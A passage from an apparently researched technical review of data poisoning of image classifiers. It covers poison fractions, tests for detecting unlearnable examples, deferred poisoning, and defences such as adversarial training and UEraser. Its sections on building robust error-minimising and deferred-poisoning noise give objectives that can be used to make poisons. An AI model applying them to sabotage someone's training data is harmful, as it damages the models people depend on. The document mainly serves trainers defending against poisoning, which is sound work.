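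Yu and Sakuma defend the 40% minimum by pointing out that a trainer would need a lot of clean data to get below it. That argument is fair for the owner of a large dataset but is little help to an individual whose photographs are a tiny part of a web scrape. Yu and Sakuma also concede that a trainer can find the poisoned source by training a separate model on each source and comparing the models' accuracy, which worked every time in their tests.

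*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) also reports harm from a partial poison. Training on the clean half of a dataset gave 91.16% test accuracy, and adding the poisoned half lowered this to 69.68%. This contradicts results for older poisons, which changed accuracy by less than two points at the same share. The perturbation budget is the first thing to check in any such claim, since Yu and Sakuma needed three times the usual budget to get a comparable drop.

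### Adding a few per cent of new points

A poisoner who can add examples with any content and labels may need a much smaller share. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked linear classifiers by adding poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean data. Test error rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews, even though the trainer first removed outliers. That is an increase of about six or seven percentage points in test error for each percentage point of poison.

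The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure, which is more than most real attackers would know. Koh and colleagues chose this as a worst case for the trainer, and report that the attack is still strong when the attacker doesn't know the test set.

Neural networks are much harder to damage this way. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) notes that the attack by Muñoz-González and colleagues lowered neural networks' accuracy by less than 1%. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), Lu, Kamath and Yu developed a stronger attack that produces thousands of poisoned points in one pass. They had hoped that poisoning a fraction ε of the data would lower accuracy by far more than ε, as it can in simpler settings, but they did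 not achieve this and list it as a limitation.

Lu (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild*, shows that the damage from this attack grows only modestly as the poisoner adds more points, up to one for every clean example. Two older attacks also became weaker on a pair of MNIST digits as the training set grew, even though the poisoned share stayed at 3%. Small demonstrations can therefore exaggerate the risk to a large dataset.

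One likely reason for the difference is that a large network can fit a few odd points without changing its answers elsewhere, while a linear classifier has to move its whole boundary. Consistent with this, Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation can make a linear classifier more vulnerable because it leaves the classifier less able to fit the poisoned points.

### What to ask about each source

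A trainer should first find out what share of each class comes from each source, because a source's share of the whole dataset can be misleading. Suppose a dataset has 60 classes of 1,000 images. One supplier provides 30% of every class, and another provides all the images in three classes, which is 5% of the total. If the first supplier poisons all its images within the usual budget, the trainer loses at most about as much accuracy as they would by discarding 30% of the data. If the second supplier does the same, the model may fail completely on those three classes.

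The trainer should next check whether the sources are independent. Images from a thousand photographers may all pass through one hosting service or one labelling contractor, and anyone who can alter files there controls the whole set. The trainer should also check which classes would have no examples left if a given source were removed, and look for a second supplier for those classes first.

Exposure also depends on whether a source can only alter inputs or can also add examples and choose their labels. An outsider who can submit 3% extra messages with labels of their choosing is a serious threat to a spam filter built on a linear model. The same 3% is a much smaller risk to the overall accuracy of a deep image classifier, unless the poisoned examples make up all of a class.

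## Detecting poisoned data

A trainer can look for poison by comparing a trained model's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on clean images, or by testing the training data alone. The comparison is more dependable but requires some clean images. Tests on the data alone don't, but they miss some poisons and can flag an easy clean dataset as poisoned.

### Comparing accuracy, step by step

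The comparison needs a trusted set of labelled images for the same task, which the trainer collected independently of the suspect source. Two hundred images are enough to tell a ruined model from a good one, because if the true accuracy is 10% or 90%, the measured accuracy will usually be within about four points of it. Detecting a loss of two or three points takes a few thousand images, and checking each class separately takes at least twenty or so images per class.

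1. Set aside a random tenth of the suspect data, train on the rest, and record the training accuracy.
2. Measure accuracy on the tenth set aside.
3. Measure accuracy on the trusted set, overall and for each class, using the same resizing, cropping and scaling.
4. Train a control model on part of the trusted set alone, and test it on the remaining trusted images and on the suspect ones.

If the control also fails on trusted images, the likely causes are errors in the code or the trusted labels, or too little trusted data. If it does well on them, its errors on the suspect images help distinguish between the remaining explanations.

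| Likely cause | Training set | Split of the same source | Trusted set | Control model on suspect images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | High | Chance | Chance | Chance |
| Ordinary overfitting | High | Lower | About the same as the split | About the same as on trusted images |
| Preprocessing mismatch | High | High | Low | Low |
| Distribution shift | High | High | Somewhat lower | Somewhat lower |
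| Planted noise, all images | High | High | Near or below chance | Mostly normal, but low for error-maximising noise |
| Planted noise, one class | High | High | Normal except for that class | Usually normal |

These patterns follow from how each fault works and are not measured detection rates. Test accuracy should recover once the trainer corrects a preprocessing mismatch, such as swapped colour channels. A distribution shift, say from studio photographs to phone snapshots, should lower each model's accuracy on the other's data. Planted noise barely alters the picture, so the control model should recognise most suspect images even though the suspect model fails on trusted ones. Error-maximising noise is an exception because the poisoner designed it to make a network trained on clean data misclassify images.

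Normal accuracy on the trusted set shows that this training run was not seriously harmed, but the data may still be poisoned. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, trained several networks on CIFAR-10 poisoned with autoregressive noise. A ResNet-18 had 17.18% accuracy on clean test images, while a DenseNet-121 had 82.51%.

### Why a split of the poisoned source looks excellent

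The images set aside in step 2 can carry the same shortcut as the training images, so the network can score well on them too. Zhu and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10.

| Poison | Poisoned validation images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Random class-wise noise | 100.0% | 10.46% |
| Class-wise pattern of 16 flat regions | 100.0% | 15.27% |
| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 99.99% | 10.02% |
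| Neural tangent attack | 99.98% | 10.10% |
| Autoregressive noise | 99.98% | 13.63% |

They then moved the noise from one image to an image of a different class. For all seven poisons in this test, the network chose the class that the noise came from at least 99.5% of the time and the class of the new image at most 0.18% of the time.

Sample-wise noise carries over to unseen images because the changes made to each image still have something in common. One measure of this similarity is cosine similarity, which is 1 for patterns pointing in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. Error-minimising noise averaged 0.123 within a class and 0.002 between classes. Autoregressive noise averaged close to zero in both cases, because those images share a rule rather than a pattern.

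Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence for the one-pixel shortcut in *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*. When they trained on a half-poisoned dataset, accuracy on unseen poisoned images neared 100% within a few passes through the data. The earlier test with matching filters showed that the class-specific blur also works on new images.

Someone who uses such a split to decide when to stop training may therefore choose a late, useless version of the network over an earlier one that still recognised clean images.

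### A linear test on CIFAR-10

Zhu and colleagues propose a test that requires no clean images. The trainer fits a linear classifier to the suspect data and calls the dataset poisoned if training accuracy exceeds 70%.

For CIFAR-10, the classifier has ten outputs. Each is a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values plus a constant, which makes 30,730 adjustable numbers in all. The results were:

- On clean CIFAR-10, the classifier fitted 46.53% of the training images, or about 23,265 of 50,000.
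- On CIFAR-10 with sample-wise error-minimising noise, it fitted 99.99%, or all but about five.

The 70% bound is 35,000 images, so the test passes the first dataset and flags the second by a wide margin. The figure for clean data varies with the set-up, but the other linear models described earlier also stayed well below the bound.

With random class-wise noise, the classifier needs no training. Zhu and colleagues changed every pixel value by 8/255 up or down and used the ten noise patterns as the weights, which classified 49,963 of the 50,000 images correctly. Multiplying a noise pattern by itself, value by value, and adding up the products gives 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3.0. Doing the same with the patterns of two different classes typically gives about 0.05 or −0.05, because positive and negative products cancel. Most of the photograph's contribution cancels too.

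They also prove that noise of this kind makes a dataset linearly separable if the images are large enough. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of separability is negative, so the evidence in this case comes from the experiment.

### Two tests for poisons the linear classifier misses

The first alternative keeps the 70% bound but uses a two-layer network with as many hidden units as there are pixel values. This network can fit some noise that a linear model can't. Zhu and colleagues advise against a third layer, because the network would then fit clean data too well for the test to work.

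The second is the bias-shifting test. The trainer splits the suspect data in two, shifts every pixel value in the training part up or down by 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1), trains a ResNet-18 on it, and measures the network's accuracy on the unshifted part. A network that learned from the pictures should do badly after such a large change in brightness, while one that learned the planted pattern can often still detect it. The data again counts as poisoned if accuracy is above 70%.

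| CIFAR-10 training data | Linear | Two-layer | Shift of −0.5 | Shift of +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.53% | 57.33% | 49.08% | 42.12% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 99.99% | 99.77% | 97.85% | 100.0% |
| Error-maximising | 80.48% | 98.52% | 99.96% | 99.20% |
| Neural tangent attack | 97.39% | 99.13% | 90.82% | 95.26% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 99.94% | 99.78% | 98.66% | 85.13% |
| Autoregressive | 46.96% | 96.75% | 90.96% | 99.98% |
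| Class-specific blurring | 97.89% | 80.40% | 13.62% | 25.08% |
| Contrastive poisoning | 47.49% | 56.87% | 81.31% | 78.28% |

The linear test misses autoregressive noise, scoring it within half a point of clean data. It also misses contrastive poisoning, which targets networks that learn without labels. Zhu and colleagues say that the two-layer test and the −0.5 shift each detect every poison, but in their own results the two-layer test misses contrastive poisoning and the shift misses blurring. A trainer should run both tests to detect both poisons.

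The evaluation covered 30 poisoned datasets across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). At the 70% bound, the linear test missed six, the two-layer test and the −0.5 shift missed one each, and the +0.5 shift missed two. None of the tests flagged any of the three clean datasets, but three is far too few to establish a false positive rate. A test that wrongly flagged 60% of clean datasets would still have about a 6% chance of passing all three.

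Training speed is another clue that data may be poisoned. When Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with an initial learning rate of 0.0001, a thousandth of their usual rate, it did not converge on clean CIFAR-10 but still reached 100% training accuracy on poisoned versions. They did not develop this into a detection test with a threshold.

### When the dataset tests give the wrong answer

Random cropping and flipping can break up the pattern that the linear test looks for, so the test can miss the poison. The two-layer test still works after these changes, but not after stronger ones. With random resizing, colour changes and conversion to grey added, the two-layer network fitted nearly the same share of clean CIFAR-10 (27.41%) as of the version with error-minimising noise (27.28%). The trainer should therefore run the tests on the files as supplied, without augmentation.

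**Mixed datasets.** Clean images lower the detection score. Zhu and colleagues tried the −0.5 shift on five poisons at different poison fractions. It detected all five when 60% or more of the images were poisoned, two at 40% and one at 20%. The linear test has a similar limit. Even if it fitted every poisoned image and its usual 46.53% of clean ones, it would fit more than 70% of the whole dataset only if more than about 44% of the images were poisoned.

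Missing a minority of poisoned images usually does little harm to accuracy, as the tests of poison fraction showed, but missing a single class that is entirely poisoned is dangerous. In a ten-class dataset, that class is only 10% of the images, so a test on the whole dataset would probably miss it. The trainer could instead check the linear classifier's accuracy on each class. It would be suspicious if one class were fitted almost perfectly while the others were near 45%. Nobody has reported detection rates for this per-class test.

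The 70% bound can misclassify clean data that is easy to fit. A linear classifier fits more than 90% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, so the bound would label MNIST as poisoned. Two-class problems are also easier to fit, since random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

**Small datasets and large images.** A linear classifier with d inputs can fit any labels on up to d + 1 examples, unless the examples are arranged in an unusual way. Almost any dataset of 3,000 CIFAR-10-sized images would therefore fail the test. For colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, d is 150,528, so a clean dataset of 100,000 images would fail too. Shrinking the images helps but may remove the poison.

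If the trainer has trusted data, comparing the suspect data with it is safer than using a fixed bound. The trainer can fit the same linear classifier to equal numbers of trusted and suspect images and look for a large gap between the two fits. This works for easy tasks but not for tiny samples, where both fits may be perfect. Scoring the classifier on a held-out split of each source helps with tiny samples, because a shared pattern will carry over to new images, unlike a fit due only to the number of inputs.

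### Finding the individual poisoned images

A dataset test tells the trainer that something is wrong but not which images to remove. Yu, Zheng and colleagues' method, iterative filtering, tries to find them by using the fact that networks learn poisoned images sooner than clean ones. It needs only the mixed dataset and its labels. With ten classes it works as follows:

1. Split the images at random into two halves. Train a classifier with 20 outputs on one half, and stop early.
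2. Run it on the other half. Give every misclassified image a new label, so that a misclassified bird moves from "bird" to "probably clean bird".
3. Split the whole dataset again and repeat with the new labels. The classifier now learns to separate the two kinds of bird, so more clean birds move across.
4. Once during the process, train a ten-class network on the images still under suspicion. Run it on the images already moved, and return any that it classifies correctly to the suspects.
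5. Stop when fewer than 2% of the images move in a round. The images with their original labels are the suspected poisons.

The extra classes matter most. Without them, average accuracy at separating clean images from error-minimising ones fell from 94.3% to 85.3%.

The error rates that Yu and colleagues report don't match their formulas, but they do match the share of flagged images that are clean and the share of unflagged images that are poisoned. On that reading, the published CIFAR-10 results imply the rates below. Each cell gives the share of poisoned images detected, then the share of clean images wrongly flagged.

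| Share poisoned | Error-minimising | One-pixel shortcut | Separable patches | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% / under 1% | 58% / 1% | 7% / 3% | 2% / 2% |
| 40% | 72% / under 1% | 83% / under 1% | 52% / 1% | Under 1% / under 1% |
| 60% | 97% / 6% | 94% / 3% | 94% / 6% | 2% / under 1% |
| 80% | Nearly 100% / 9% | 95% / under 1% | 98% / 13% | 98% / 82% |

The method works well on three of the four poisons when most of the images are poisoned. When only 20% are poisoned, its overall accuracy on error-minimising noise is 83.3%, compared with 80% for calling every image clean. It fails on autoregressive noise whatever share of the images is poisoned. The 98% at the bottom right comes from flagging about 95% of the dataset, including clean images.

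When only a small share of the data was poisoned, detection worked better on larger photographs. With error-minimising noise added to 20% of a 100-class ImageNet subset, the same calculation gives a detection rate of about 94% and a false positive rate of about 7%.

Yu and colleagues also tried two detectors designed for backdoors. On CIFAR-10 these averaged 56.1% and 50.4% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for iterative filtering, so backdoor detectors are unlikely to find this kind of poison.

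The tests cover only datasets that were 20% to 80% poisoned, so they don't show how many images iterative filtering would flag in a clean one. Some clean images are easy to learn and could remain among the suspects, and removing them would make the sample less representative. A trainer should therefore confirm that a dataset is poisoned before using the method to decide what to remove.

### Curvature with respect to the input

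Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, look for signs of poisoning in the trained model using the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves as the image changes in different directions.

For a small change δ to an image x, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δᵀ∇L + ½ δᵀHδ.

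A backdoor trigger is a small change to the input that has a large effect on the loss. If the gradient ∇L is close to zero, the second-order term in the loss's Taylor expansion must account for most of that effect, so the Hessian H must have a large eigenvalue in the trigger's direction. If a trigger changes m pixel values by a and raises the loss by ΔL, the predicted eigenvalue is 2ΔL/(a²m). For example, if it changes four pixel values by 1 and raises the loss by 6, the predicted eigenvalue is 3. The trainer would look for eigenvalues much larger than the rest.

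In logistic regression on MNIST, a backdoor greatly increased the largest eigenvalue of this matrix but hardly changed that of the more familiar Hessian, which uses derivatives with respect to the weights.

Granziol and Flynn's work is a weak basis for detecting unlearnable examples because it covers mislabelled images with a common trigger, whereas unlearnable examples have correct labels and often no common pattern. Class-wise noise is the closest match, since it can act as a trigger for its class. Granziol and Flynn describe their detection algorithms as preliminary, and their theory provides no tested threshold for correctly labelled poisons.

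### Deferred poisoning

All the accuracy comparisons above depend on a poisoned model doing badly on clean images. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024; presented at AAAI 2026) describes an attack designed to produce a model that classifies clean images normally but fails when an image contains a little noise.

Their method also uses the input Hessian. The poisoner alternates between two steps:

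1. Train the surrogate to classify both the clean and the altered images.
2. Hold the surrogate fixed and adjust the noise to lower L(f(x + δ), y) − tr(HᵀH).

The second term is the sum of the squared entries of H, so lowering the whole expression keeps the loss small while making it curve sharply around each image. Computing H takes about eight seconds per CIFAR-10 image, so He and colleagues instead multiply H by a single vector, which takes about 0.008 seconds. This lets them poison all of CIFAR-10 in about four hours. The budget is only 3/255.

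The table shows accuracy on clean images and a robustness score. The score is the size of the smallest change that fools the model, found with the DeepFool attack and given as a percentage of the size of the image.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy, clean → poisoned | Robustness, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 72% → 72% | 0.28% → 0.09% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81% → 76% | 1.24% → 0.39% |
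| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 89% → 75% | 1.19% → 0.32% |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 95% → 88% | 5.39% → 1.10% |

He and colleagues describe the clean and poisoned accuracies as almost the same, which is true on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10, though, accuracy drops by 14 points, which a trainer who knows what to expect would easily notice. Their clean ResNet-18 also scored only 81% on CIFAR-10, compared with the usual 94% or so, and the attack might behave differently against a better-trained network.

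Poisoning only part of the data is harder to notice. With 40% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, VGG16 lost only two percentage points of accuracy, while its robustness score fell from 1.19% to 0.73%. With 20% poisoned, the score fell only to 1.03%, and the model resisted the other two attacks in the test better than the model trained on clean data did.

To check for deferred poisoning, the trainer can add a fifth step to the accuracy comparison: add random noise to the trusted images and test both models again. In He and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise lowered the clean VGG16's accuracy from 89% to 80% and the poisoned one's from 75% to 45%. The difference was smaller for ResNet-18, where the clean model lost 21 points and the poisoned one lost 35. Because some loss under noise is normal, the control model is essential. It should have the same architecture as the suspect model and,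 as far as possible, the same amount of training data.

Ordinary adversarial training may not be enough to repair a suspect model that is much more fragile than a clean one. It raised the poisoned VGG16's robustness to another attack, the fast gradient sign method, from 0.58% to only 0.71%, compared with 1.86% for the clean model. Training that directly penalised curvature with respect to the input raised it to 1.72%.

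## Training so that the poison does not take hold

If every training image is poisoned, removing the poisoned ones leaves nothing to train on, as Tao, Feng and colleagues point out in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021). The trainer can instead clean the images first, for example by compressing them, or change how the network trains on them. The best-tested change is adversarial training, which researchers first developed to protect finished models from adversarial examples.

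### Adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises the loss on the images as supplied. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst nearby version of each image:

min over θ of the average over the training set of [ max over ‖a‖ ≤ ρ of L(f(x̂ + a; θ), y) ].

Here x̂ is a poisoned image, a is a change the trainer computes, and ρ is the training radius, the largest change the trainer allows. For each batch, the trainer computes new changes by running several PGD steps to raise the current network's loss, then updates the weights on the resulting images.

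The linear model used earlier to explain the perturbation budget shows why this helps. In that model, a poison of 8/255 raised the output for the correct class by about 9.6. A trainer using the same radius lowers the output by the same amount, so the planted pattern no longer reduces the loss and the network can only reduce it by using the picture.

Tao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, setting both the poison budget and the training radius to 8/255. As a control, they trained with random noise of up to the same size.

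| Poison | Ordinary training | Random noise added | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| DeepConfuse | 15.76% | 17.10% | 82.84% |
| Error-maximising, class-targeted | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| Error-minimising, from a fixed surrogate | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
| Error-maximising, class-wise | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |
| Random, class-wise | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |

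Adversarial training gave about the same accuracy on poisoned data as on clean data, so nearly all the remaining drop in accuracy comes from the method itself. Fowl and colleagues got a similar result with their class-targeted noise. Adversarial training on the poisoned images reached 83.01% accuracy, compared with 94.56% for ordinary training on clean images.

Adversarial training can reduce accuracy much more on harder tasks. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose accuracy on clean ImageNet fell from 76.13% to 47.91% with adversarial training, and they expect poisoned data to lower it further. Their smaller ResNet-18 reached about 45% with ordinary training on a tenth of the clean images, so someone training on ImageNet with even a modest clean set might do about as well by discarding the suspect data.

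### The guarantee and its conditions

Tao and colleagues prove that, for any classifier f,

expected loss on clean data ≤ expected worst-case loss within ε of the poisoned data,

provided that the poisoner changed no input by more than ε and left the labels alone. The reason is simple. If the poisoned image is within ε of the original, then the original is within ε of the poisoned image. It is therefore one of the versions that the worst case covers, and its loss can't exceed the maximum. For example, if a network keeps the right label under every allowed change for 60% of the poisoned images, it must classify at least 60% of the originals correctly.

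The theorem is useful only if training can make the worst-case loss small. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the trainer may underestimate that loss. The theorem also doesn't establish that a low loss on the training images carries over to new ones. Tao and colleagues acknowledge the last two limitations, and add that adversarial training may widen differences in accuracy between groups.

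The radius and the poison budget must also use the same measure of size. A one-pixel shortcut can change a pixel's value by the whole range, so training with a radius of 8/255 isn't guaranteed to stop it. Class-specific blurring can also change pixels by more than 8/255.

Tao and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a two-class problem. Each example has one strong feature with mean y, where y is +1 or −1, and many weak features with mean ηy. The poisoner can move each feature by 2η, which is enough to reverse or triple the means of the weak features. The best ordinary linear classifier weights each feature by its mean. The best adversarially trained one first shrinks every mean towards zero by the training radius, so it ignores any feature whose mean is smaller than the radius.

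With η = 0.01, a standard deviation of 1 and 10,000 weak features, the model implies these accuracies on clean data:

| Training data | Ordinary classifier | Adversarially trained, radius 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Weak features reversed | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| Weak features tripled | 89.7% | 92.1% |

On clean data, adversarial training discards the weak features and loses eight points of accuracy. Discarding them is right when the poisoner has reversed them. If the poisoner has instead tripled them, adversarial training shrinks the means, which almost exactly undoes the poison, and the classifier does better than one trained adversarially on clean data. This may be why the error-minimising noise in the previous table gave 86.74%, slightly more than the clean 85.18%.

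### Choosing the training radius

A larger radius protects against larger changes but lowers accuracy. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues (2022) varied the radius while keeping the poison budget at 8/255. These are clean test accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training radius | Clean data | Error-minimising | Error-maximising | Neural tangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66% | 13.20% | 22.51% | 16.27% |
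| 1/255 | 93.74% | 22.08% | 92.16% | 41.53% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 90.53% | 85.13% |
| 3/255 | 90.90% | 87.71% | 89.55% | 89.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 88.02% | 88.96% |

A radius of half the poison budget was enough for all three poisons, and error-maximising noise needed only an eighth of the budget. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient but often stricter than necessary. On a 100-class ImageNet subset, a radius of 1/255 raised accuracy with error-minimising noise from 1.26% to 74.88%, compared with 80.66% for ordinary training on clean data. This gap of 5.78 percentage points is much smaller than the drop on full ImageNet would lead one to expect.

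The best radius depends on the rest of the training procedure. Zhu and colleagues, who designed the linear detection test, trained on error-minimising noise without the usual cropping and flipping. Accuracy was 10.13% at a radius of 2/255 and 69.92% at 4/255, peaked at 76.53% at 6/255, and fell to 72.13% at 8/255.

Adversarial training can also make poisoned images useful in a mixed dataset. Fu and colleagues added error-minimising noise to 80% of CIFAR-10 and trained adversarially with a radius of 2/255. Accuracy was 91.14%, compared with 83.37% from training on the clean 20% alone. With ordinary training and the same fraction of images poisoned, Huang and colleagues gained only 2.5 percentage points from the poisoned images.

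If the trainer knows where the shortcut is, adversarial training can work better when it changes only that region than when it allows equal changes everywhere. Tao and colleagues used a two-class dataset that places a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, so that either half predicts the label. Networks ordinarily learn only the digit, and a VGG-16 scored 49.1% when the test digits were random. An earlier attempt at adversarial training, with changes of up to 0.3 across the whole image, gave 51.6%. Tao and colleagues allowed changes of up to 1 in the digit and none in the photograph, which gave 91.2%. A trainer rarely knows this much about a real poison, but might if the poison is a visible patch or dot.

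### Poisons built to survive adversarial training

Fu and colleagues designed robust error-minimising noise to keep the loss low even after the trainer re-perturbs the images. They add a third step to the error-minimising objective:

min over θ of the average of [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρᵤ of E_t max over ‖a‖ ≤ ρₐ of L(f(t(x + δ) + a; θ), y) ].

The poisoner chooses δ within the poison budget ρᵤ. The variable a simulates the change the trainer will make, within the radius ρₐ that the poisoner expects. A random transformation, such as a crop, is written t, and E_t is the average over these transformations. To update δ, the poisoner draws several transformations, uses PGD to find the a that gives the highest loss for each, and then moves δ to lower the average loss while holding those values of a fixed.

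The poison budget has to be larger than the expected radius. Otherwise the perturbation a could cancel the poison δ, and the worst-case loss could never be lower than the loss on the clean image. This is the same reasoning as in Tao and colleagues' theorem, applied to the poisoner.

With a poison budget of 8/255 and both the expected and the actual training radius at 4/255, a ResNet-18 scored:

| Dataset | Adversarial training, clean data | Adversarial training, robust noise |
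|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.51% | 48.16% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.50% | 27.10% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 66.62% | 41.66% |

These losses are large, but the networks still score well above chance. The noise's effect also depends heavily on the random transformations. When Fu and colleagues computed the noise without them, adversarial training brought test accuracy on CIFAR-10 back to 89.41%.

A trainer can also defeat this noise by changing the network. At the same radius, a DenseNet-121 scored 81.48% after training on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images and 83.27% after training on clean ones, while a ResNet-50 scored 40.65% and 89.79%. Fu and colleagues suspect that DenseNet-121's own limitations under adversarial training partly explain this result, but on poisoned data it still gives the trainer about twice the accuracy of the ResNet-50.

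A larger radius should also help, since the theorem applies to this noise once the radius reaches 8/255. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison of defences, adversarial training reached 81.06% accuracy on robust error-minimising noise.

Wen and colleagues (2023) designed EntF, the representation-based poison mentioned earlier, to work even when the training radius is as large as the poison budget. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, EntF makes images of different classes share features, either by pushing each image away from its class average or by pulling it towards the average of the nearest other class.

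Zhu and colleagues measured 73.61% accuracy on EntF with adversarial training, roughly ten points below their results on most other poisons. The theorem allows this. If the network represents images of different classes similarly, the worst-case loss on the poisoned data stays high, and the theorem then permits a high loss on clean data too. But the same network reached 83.10% with no defence, and Fang and colleagues found almost no damage under ordinary training. EntF therefore mainly harms a trainer who uses adversarial training as a precaution.

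### How far the poison budget must exceed the radius

Tao and colleagues give a radius at which the trainer has a guarantee. Conversely, Zhu and colleagues ask how large the poison budget must be before some poison can survive training at a given radius.

In adversarial training, the trainer can change each poisoned image within a given radius. If a linear classifier can still separate all the possible versions by class, the planted pattern remains available to the network throughout training. Two results have been proved about when such a poison exists.

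The first says that a poison budget of four times the training radius ε is enough, provided that

e^(−dε²/8) + e^(−d/50) ≤ 1/(2NC),

where d is the number of values per image, N the number of images and C the number of classes. For CIFAR-10 this condition holds only if ε is at least about 0.19, or 48/255, so the poison budget would have to be more than three quarters of the pixel range. For ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels the minimum radius is still nearly 9/255. Zhu and colleagues say that the failure of a 2/255 radius against 8/255 poisons verifies the theorem, but the condition doesn't hold at that radius.

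The second, more useful result is that if a poison with budget ε can make a dataset linearly separable, then a poison with budget ε + η can keep it separable against a training radius of η. With two classes, the proof idea is that the poisoner adds an extra η to every value in the direction that favours the correct class, and the trainer's worst change can at most cancel this addition.

Whether a poison withstands adversarial training depends on how far its budget exceeds the training radius. Zhu and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, error-minimising noise made 93.15% of the images linearly separable at a budget of 2/255, 99.87% at 4/255 and 99.99% at 8/255. A poison with a budget of 16/255 exceeds a radius of 8/255 by 8/255, so it can still leave nearly all the images separable. Zhu and colleagues use this to explain an earlier report that adversarial training at 8/255 failed against such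 a poison. The difference needed shrinks as images get larger, in proportion to √(log(NC)/d), which makes large photographs easier to poison.

Both theorems show that a suitable poison exists, but they don't guarantee that any particular one will work. When Huang and colleagues raised their error-minimising noise to 24/255 but kept the training radius at 8/255, accuracy was still 79%. Like autoregressive noise, robust error-minimising noise works without making the data fully linearly separable; it made only 78.49% of CIFAR-10 separable.

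### Ordinary augmentation, private training and early stopping

Adversarial training is slow because every PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary update. With ten steps per batch, training takes roughly eleven times as long. Researchers have therefore tried to disrupt the poison with methods that need less computation.

Three common augmentations are Mixup, which blends two images and their labels; CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels to match; and Cutout, which blanks out a patch. Differentially private training (DPSGD) limits the size of the gradients and adds noise to them, so that small changes in the training data have less effect on the model. The table shows clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from two sets of experiments with a ResNet-18. A dash means the experiment didn't include that measure.

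| Measure | Error-maximising, class-targeted (Fowl) | Error-minimising, sample-wise (Huang) | Error-minimising, class-wise (Huang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.25% | 19.93% | 16.42% |
| Cutout | 8.11% | 19.30% | 14.62% |
| CutMix | 10.09% | 22.40% | 16.19% |
| Mixup | 15.86% | 58.51% | 17.63% |
| Random noise | 6.55% | – | – |
| DPSGD | 24.61% | – | – |
| Fast AutoAugment | – | 42.70% | 22.89% |

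Cutout, CutMix, random noise and DPSGD are all inadequate defences. Cutout and CutMix probably fail because the poison covers the whole image, so any visible patch still contains some of it. Random noise fails because its effects on the output mostly cancel out, as in the linear model. DPSGD can limit the influence of one unusual example, but here every image pushes the network towards the same kind of shortcut. Fowl and colleagues report that DPSGD also often lowers accuracy heavily.

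Fast AutoAugment, which rotates images, changes their contrast, brightness and sharpness, and applies Cutout, works better when a class contains more than one noise pattern. In Huang and colleagues' test with two sets of class-wise noise, it raised accuracy from 25.41% to 56.20%. Data from several independent poisoners may therefore be easier to defend than data from one.

Early stopping adds no training time, and it helps against class-wise random noise if the trainer stops at about the fifteenth pass through the data, before test accuracy collapses. Against class-wise error-maximising noise, test accuracy reaches about 50% at best. With error-minimising noise, Huang and colleagues found that test accuracy stayed below 23% throughout training, so there was no good time to stop. The trainer also needs clean images to find when test accuracy peaks.

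### Training on the hardest augmentation

Random augmentation often leaves the poison intact, so Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Unlearnable*, choose the augmentation that the network finds hardest. Their method, UEraser, has the same form as adversarial training, but the inner step searches over transformations instead of small pixel changes:

min over θ of the average of [ max over T in A of L(f(T(x̂); θ), y) ],

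where A is the set of available transformations. Each one applies a fractal-based distortion, then a randomly chosen standard augmentation, and finally a random swap of the colour channels. Training works as follows:

1. Make K randomly transformed copies of each image in the batch.
2. Compute the current network's loss on each copy.
3. Keep the copy with the highest loss and update the weights on those copies.
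4. After a set number of passes through the data, reduce K to 1 and finish training with ordinary random transformations.

UEraser's transformations change pixel values by far more than the poisoner's budget of 8/255 but leave the subject recognisable, so poison within that budget has little protection against them. The trainer also avoids the loss of accuracy that comes with a large training radius. A faster version, UEraser-Lite, uses K = 1 throughout.

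Qin and colleagues report that UEraser reaches 95.24% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 poisoned with error-minimising noise, about the same as ordinary training on clean images. Zhu and colleagues got 86.37% when they ran UEraser on the same kind of poison, slightly better than adversarial training in their comparison. The nine-point gap suggests that the result depends on the training set-up or the version of the noise.

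### Noise from a simpler network

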